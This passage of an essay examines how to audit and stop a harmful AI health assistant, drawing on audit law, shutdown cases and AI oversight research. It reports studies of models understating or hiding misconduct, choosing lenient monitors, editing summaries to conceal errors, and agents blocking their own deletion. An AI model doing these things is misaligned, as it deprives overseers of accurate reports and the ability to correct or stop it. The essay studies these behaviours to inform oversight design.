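The second team would need its own list of cases. If it only rechecked deaths already in the audit, it would never find one that the auditor had left out. It could instead investigate a random 20% of the deaths that hospitals had flagged. If the auditor had left out ten of the flagged deaths, the second team would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the auditor had left out four, which can be enough to change a close verdict, the team would have a 41% chance of missing them all. When the verdict is close, the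 recheck therefore needs to be much larger than the one in Gujarat.

The larger difficulty is that two honest auditors of the assistant could disagree about the baseline or the value of a life, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Someone would have to settle those measures beforehand, so that the second team checked only facts. Paying auditors to agree with the second team could also backfire. If it was unclear whether the assistant's advice had caused a patient's death, an auditor might leave the death out because other auditors usually omitted such cases.

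An operator that earns $30 million a year from the assistant can also offer an auditor far more than a textile factory could, perhaps through a consulting contract a few years later. Banning such contracts would be as important as the lottery.

### New York's hiring law

New York City requires a much weaker kind of audit for some AI systems. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

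The law bars auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer, but it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer whose ratio is 0.3 has to publish the ratio but can keep using the tool.

Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law.

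The city had the same trouble. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). According to the press release, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the city struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

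Gujarat's regulator began with a list of factories, which are hard to hide, yet about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year. People can't see the employer's software that rejects them, so an audit law for such tools needs a register that somebody checks. New York City doesn't fully have one even for its own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how the city relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use, though the city points out that its latest annual list was the longest so far.

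The health assistant is a public service, so a regulator would at least know that it exists. The more useful lesson from New York is that an operator has little reason to change if all it risks from publishing a bad result is embarrassment.

### How people have stopped automated systems

Formal audits have played only a part in ending harmful systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Often, officials ended a system because they doubted that it worked. Lawsuits, press investigations and civil-society campaigns also led to cancellations, frequently in combination.

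In 2017, the child-welfare agency in Illinois dropped software that estimated children's risk of serious harm, because the software didn't work. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that it had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90% chance of death or injury, but had failed to flag some children who then died. People could tell from these results that the software was useless, without having to put a price on a life.

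A court ended SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Campaigners and a trade union federation had sued the state, and in February 2020 the court, in The Hague, ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges weighed benefit against harm by asking whether the fight against fraud justified the intrusion, but they didn't add up the effects on individuals. They also counted it against the state that they couldn't check how the system's risk model worked, because the state had kept it secret.

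In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or possible harm, and found six phases, which can repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Somebody notices a problem, works out its cause and tells others. Critics and the owner then argue about it until the owner, or someone with power over the owner, decides to abandon the algorithm.

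An audit is most useful in the first two phases. If it stays confidential, it may never reach the third. These studies cover only systems that people stopped, so they can't show how often an alarming audit leads to no action. Perez's count of unused stops suggests this could be common.

### What auditors miss

Some harms happen far from the operator. Low-paid workers may have labelled the model's training data in poor conditions, or a data centre may have strained a town's water supply. Züger and colleagues ask about hardware, energy and emissions, but they ask the project's own staff, who may not know the answers if the health assistant's operator rents its model from another company. Some of Kim and colleagues' experts noted that an auditor might have to skip or replace whole stages of the procedure when a company uses someone else's model.

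Auditors are also likely to miss slow changes. An audit of the assistant's first year can't measure a loss of doctors' skill that causes harm ten years later. Giving doctors the same test each year might reveal a decline, but only if somebody tested them before the assistant arrived. Staff may also leave or forget over time. In both of Kim and colleagues' trials, some of the original staff had left, and a remaining participant found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago.

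An operator could also deliberately withhold an unfavourable internal study, as easily from an auditor as from its own ledger. If the auditor notices the gap, Kim and colleagues' procedure rates the system "inadequate access", which is separate from failing. An operator might well prefer that rating to a finding that its service does more harm than good.

The Hague court's approach is better here. A regulator could presume that withheld evidence is unfavourable and pause the service until the operator produces it. This would be unfair to an operator that lost a document by accident, but a pause is reversible and the operator could end it by cooperating.

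### Who can order a stop in December 2026

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check those controls against.

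Under the pledge, the companies hire their own auditors, which is the weakness that Gujarat removed. There are only six clients, so an auditor that lost one for being too strict would lose a large part of the market. The commitments are also voluntary, so they give an auditor no legal power to stop a system.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, so an operator can't simply refuse an audit.

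But the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model only when a provider breaks the rules or the model poses a serious risk on a European scale. A provider could follow every rule while a service built on its model caused 45 deaths a year. Withdrawing the model behind the health assistant would also affect every other service that used it, and the assistant's operator could switch to a different model.

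One law older than any of these does weigh harms against benefits. It lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, treat a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used this power against an AI system, the facial recognition that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said that false matches led staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid said it had already stopped using it more than three years earlier.

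An audit that put the health assistant's balance at −$40 million would be useful evidence in a similar case. The operator would probably reply that users could have avoided the harm by seeing a doctor, but that is a weak defence when the assistant had just told them they didn't need one.

European medicines law requires regulators to suspend, withdraw or change a drug's licence if they conclude that its benefits no longer outweigh its risks. That law doesn't cover AI systems, so an auditor who reached the same conclusion about the assistant would still have to persuade somebody else to act.

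## How can the ledger be used without giving the system the decision?

An auditor who has to persuade a regulator to act against the health assistant will want its ledger, since nobody else has a record of every conversation. The assistant can supply that record without deciding whether to shut down. In this middle arrangement, it keeps the ledger, sends each entry to the operator and an outside body at the same time, and may ask for a pause. It can't permanently close the service or block a closure that people have ordered.

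People often fail to use their power to stop a system, so a request for a pause should take effect by default. The operator could have 24 hours to refuse in writing, signed by a named person. Otherwise, ordinary code would pause the service for up to two weeks while an auditor investigated. The assistant may also be more willing to request a pause than decommissioning because the stakes are lower, since agents in the SURVAIVAL tests blocked restriction less often than deletion.

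### Why an admission counts for more

Suppose that one service in ten does net harm, and that harmful services raise an alarm 60% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. Of 1,000 services, 60 harmful ones and 90 good ones then raise an alarm, so an alarm raises the chance that a service is harmful from 10% to 40%, which multiplies the odds of harm by 6. Of the 850 services that raise no alarm, 40 are harmful, so silence lowers the chance only to 4.7%, which divides the odds by 2.25.

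An *asymmetric rule of evidence* applies this difference to the whole ledger by giving more weight to entries that incriminate the system than to entries that clear it. Courts reason similarly when they accept second-hand reports of a statement that went against the speaker's interests.

The difference in evidential weight between an admission and a clean declaration can be much larger than in the invented figures. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an AI agent's query had never returned its results, and 100 matching logs in which it had. The model answered a question about each log and filled in a record with a section for anything unresolved. It admitted that results were missing in 29 of the incomplete logs and reported missing results in none of the complete ones. But it declared that nothing was unresolved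 in 71 of the incomplete logs, compared with 99 of the complete ones. An admission was therefore close to conclusive, while a clean declaration multiplied the odds that a log was complete by only 1.4. The model hadn't done the logged work itself, so this test doesn't capture any bias towards its own actions.

A system can admit misbehaviour in a ledger entry while understating how serious it was. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor, and had GPT-5 decide when a report was warranted. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it, and they never reported serious misbehaviour as serious. In one case that GPT-5 rated as severe, a model reported a "low-severity bias" and explained that an AI monitor would spare humans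 the burden. When the human monitors on offer were junior, senior and lead, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior monitor. So an auditor should give weight to the system's admission but not to its opinion of how bad the harm was, and the system shouldn't choose who reads its reports.

The system's general statements about its own good conduct deserve the least weight. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with what they actually did. Direct self-reports correlated at only 0.04 with behaviour and understated harmful behaviour.

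An entry in the assistant's favour can still count in full once somebody else confirms it, but lie detectors can't yet provide that confirmation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four kinds of detector on 13 models trained to deny something that their private reasoning showed they believed. Three had median accuracies between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. The fourth read the model's reasoning and reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

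### False alarms, invented deaths and a wish to stop

In the example, 90 of the 150 alarms come from good services, so an alarm alone is a poor reason to close a service. Rewarding alarms for their own sake would make this worse. When Golchin and Wetter told models that their evaluation depended on using the reporting tools, reports rose to about 147% of the warranted number, and the increase came entirely from minor matters.

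Even a two-week pause is expensive if it often interrupts good services. Each pause of a service worth $160 million a year loses about $6 million. If one service in ten is harmful, pausing on every alarm is worthwhile only if the harmful ones do more than $240 million of net harm a year. For milder harm, the alarm should prompt an earlier audit while the service keeps running, perhaps without its advice on chest pain.

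False alarms can also come from whoever reads the ledger. In Nik Khah's *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), language models had to decide whether a scorekeeper in a simple game was honest, and they had one independently verified result that was enough to settle the question. Qwen2.5-72B caught every lying scorekeeper but called an honest one a liar 38% of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a newer model allowed to reason first may do better. Still, an AI reviewer told to distrust favourable entries could easily end up distrusting all of them, including the honest ones. The rule should discount the assistant's favourable entries without treating them as evidence of guilt.

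Ledger poisoning exploits the weight that the rule gives to bad news. The defence is to give that weight only to the assistant's reports about its own conduct. A stranger's claim that the assistant killed a relative isn't an admission, even if the assistant writes it down. Investigators can check a random sample of such claims instead of demanding full proof for each one. If the ledger receives 62 reports of deaths, 45 of them real and 17 invented by a rival, an investigator who checks 20 will confirm 14 or 15 on average, which implies about 45 real deaths, usually to within five or so. In the earlier example, demanding full medical records excluded 23 of the real deaths.

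A system that wants to stop is harder to handle, because an admission of harm is credible partly when it goes against the system's interests. If such a system raised an alarm 60% of the time whether it did harm or good, its alarms would provide no information about harm. The auditor could discover this by checking past alarms, since about 40% should prove correct for an ordinary service but only 10% for this one. The extra weight given to a system's admissions should therefore depend on how often its past admissions proved correct, rather than on a guess about its motives.

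### Combining the assistant with an auditor

We now add an auditor who misses 20% of harmful services and wrongly condemns 5% of good ones. The assistant's error rates are still 40% and 10%, and we assume for now that the two make mistakes independently.

| Who can close the service | Harmful services missed | Good services closed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone | 40% | 10% |
| The auditor alone | 20% | 5% |
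| Either of them | 8% | 14.5% |
| Only both together | 52% | 0.5% |

Letting either the assistant or the auditor close the service catches more harmful services than relying on the auditor alone. But if one service in ten is harmful and each good one is worth $160 million a year, it is the better rule only if a harmful service does more than $1.14 billion of net harm a year. Requiring both to agree protects good services, but it misses more than half of the harmful ones and gives the assistant a veto over its own closure.

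A second auditor as good as the first would be a better partner than the assistant, whether either partner could close the service alone or both had to agree. If either auditor could close it, they would miss 4% of harmful services and close 9.75% of good ones. If both had to agree, they would miss 36% of harmful services and close 0.25% of good ones.

The assistant's real advantage is that it is always watching, and the middle arrangement uses it for that. Its alarm moves the yearly audit forward, and the auditor still decides, so the error rates stay at 20% and 5%. Without an alarm, a service that turns harmful waits 26 weeks on average for its audit. With one, it waits two weeks. Since 60% of harmful services raise an alarm, the average wait is

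0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 26 = 11.6 weeks

At 200 deaths a year, that means about 45 deaths before the audit instead of 100.

### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is the weak assumption here. An auditor who reads the same conversations with the help of a similar AI model may misread the same heart attacks. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then the share of harmful services that both miss is

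m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Putting these correlations into the formula gives:

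| Correlation of misses | Harmful services that both miss | Harmful services with an alarm that the auditor wrongly dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.21 | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.56 | 19.0% | 1.0% |

At 0.56, if the assistant could also close services, it would catch almost none of the harmful ones that the auditor misses. Under the middle arrangement, a regulator could order a second audit whenever the auditor clears a service after an alarm. As the last column shows, this would give 12% of harmful services another chance of being discovered if errors were independent, but only 1% at 0.56.

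Another company's model may miss the same errors in the ledger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. The strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested shared errors about as much between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). A different kind of evidence should help more. For example, an auditor who starts from hospital records can find a heart attack that every model misread.

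### Training models to admit misconduct

The assistant's 40% miss rate can change, and several groups have tried to train models to report more of what they do wrong. The obvious method, punishing misconduct whenever a monitor detects it, can backfire. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that such a penalty favours concealment whenever the effort of hiding is smaller than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still earns more than honest work. Suppose a monitor catches 20% of concealed cheating, and cheating and hiding it each take effort worth 5% of the reward. Concealed cheating then earns 70% of the reward on average, after subtracting that effort. When the model knows it can't do a task, an honest report of failure has to earn more than that to be the better option. Somebody also has to check a sample of reports so that the model doesn't give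 up on tasks it could do.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output after its answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether its answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

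In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so the share of its misconduct that it didn't confess was higher. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it didn't confess to 22% of its misconduct.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line and argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the confession reward. A model that cheated on a test can show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. In one experiment, the same weak grader scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but it also came to confess to nearly all of its failures.

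The method has two limits that matter for a ledger. Nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and an assistant that doesn't recognise a heart attack won't know it has an error to report. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer questions honestly and still leave out what nobody thought to ask about.

Other researchers have trained models to report their own misconduct. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they secretly pursued a harmful side task. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of successful, undetected attacks from 56% to 6%, with almost no false reports in harmless runs. Self-reports and an outside monitor tended to miss different attacks, so combining them worked best. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) found that questioning specially trained models revealed their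 hidden objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The model without this training lied and scored 0.

Any of these rates could change in the next round of training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Use of an unrelated polite phrase varied just as widely until the researchers tied it to an explicit cue, after which nearly every run used it correctly. Rewarding admissions explicitly might also make the admission rate more consistent, but the operator would still have to measure it after every update.

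A drop in admissions could also mean either that the assistant is doing less harm or that it is hiding more of it. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with one that is never used in training. Suppose the training monitor catches 20% of concealed omissions and the other monitor catches 70%. If the other monitor flags 5 percentage points more entries, then about 10% of entries contain a concealed omission (0.05 ÷ (0.70 − 0.20)). This assumes that neither monitor raises false alarms and that the assistant hasn't learned to evade both.

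### What a usable ledger records

The ledger can't depend on the assistant to report its own problems. In Rocchia's second experiment, the model's written answer didn't mention the missing results in 70 of 100 cases, and its structured record, which had a field for problems, didn't mention them in any of those 70. Summaries are no safer. According to 李佳, in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"* (2026) ("When AI Starts to 'Lie'"), one OpenAI model added instructions to its own summaries to hide errors from the user.

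A usable ledger therefore starts with raw events and keeps them apart from anyone's interpretation:

| Part of the ledger | What it contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | Time, model version, question, advice and any known outcome | Ordinary software, hospitals |
| Baseline | What the user would otherwise have done | The regulator, in advance |
| Uncertainty | A range for the chance that the advice caused the outcome | The assistant proposes, the auditor may change it |
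| Accounts from those affected | What users, relatives and doctors say happened | Those people, directly |
| Repairs | What the operator changed, and whether the harm stopped | The operator, then an independent monitor |

For the man with chest pain, the software would store his question and the advice to rest, and the hospital would add his death. The baseline might be a call to the nurses' phone line. The assistant could estimate a 25% to 75% chance that its advice caused the death. His sister might write that he had his coat on to go to hospital when he read the answer. This detail would justify a higher range, and no log of the conversation could contain it.

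Sixty such cases would add up to between 15 and 45 deaths if the same doubt applied to all of them. That range is wide enough that the balance could be positive or negative, so the ledger should include the whole range.

Nobody should be able to delete an entry. The assistant and the operator could dispute the sister's account, but only by adding a reply beneath it. People also need a way to contribute in languages other than English and without going through the assistant, because the patients it served worst were those who weren't fluent in English.

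People must also be able to understand the entries. In a fictional scenario in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), automated companies gradually become harmful, and auditors learn little because the companies leave no paper trail that humans can easily read. A complete log of a million users' conversations could likewise be too long for an auditor to make sense of, so each total in the ledger should link to the particular cases behind it. Hochberg also wants developers to tell an independent body how long they took to detect a failure, and whether their repair removed the cause or only penalised the failure.

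### No Lean Season

The charity Evidence Action used this kind of outside evidence to end one of its own programmes. The programme, No Lean Season, lent farm labourers in Bangladesh about $20 each to travel for work during the months when the fields are empty. According to Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*, the charity set it up after good results from an experiment between 2008 and 2011 and another in 2014. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, named the programme a top charity at the end of 2017.

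GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* describes what followed. A randomised trial of the 2017 season, the first at full scale, found that the loans hadn't led more people to migrate. In late 2018 GiveWell withdrew its recommendation, with Evidence Action's agreement. Evidence Action stopped seeking donations for the programme but kept it running and began another trial. In February 2019, its staff reported that a government official had asked its local partner for a bribe. Evidence Action dropped the partner, and in June it closed the programme without waiting for the second trial.

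The programme closed because finding and supporting a new partner would have cost too much after such disappointing results, not because it was found to do net harm. GiveWell agreed with the closure but didn't consider the programme "bad" or "ineffective".

Evidence Action itself decided to close the programme, as a defender of self-triggered withdrawal could point out. But the charity had other programmes to run, so the closure didn't end it, and the main evidence came from a trial with a comparison group. Its own staff were a less reliable source. An outside law firm found that some of them had made contradictory and potentially misleading statements, including about a payment of roughly $400 that broke the charity's rules.

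Outsiders could also act without the charity's consent. Global Innovation Fund reports in *No Lean Season* that it suspended its funding immediately after learning of the alleged impropriety and of the deaths of people who may have used the programme's money to travel.

In the health assistant's case, the operator would be like Evidence Action and the regulator like the funders. The assistant would be more like the field staff, who immediately reported the alleged bribe request to their managers but gave investigators an incomplete account of their own payment.
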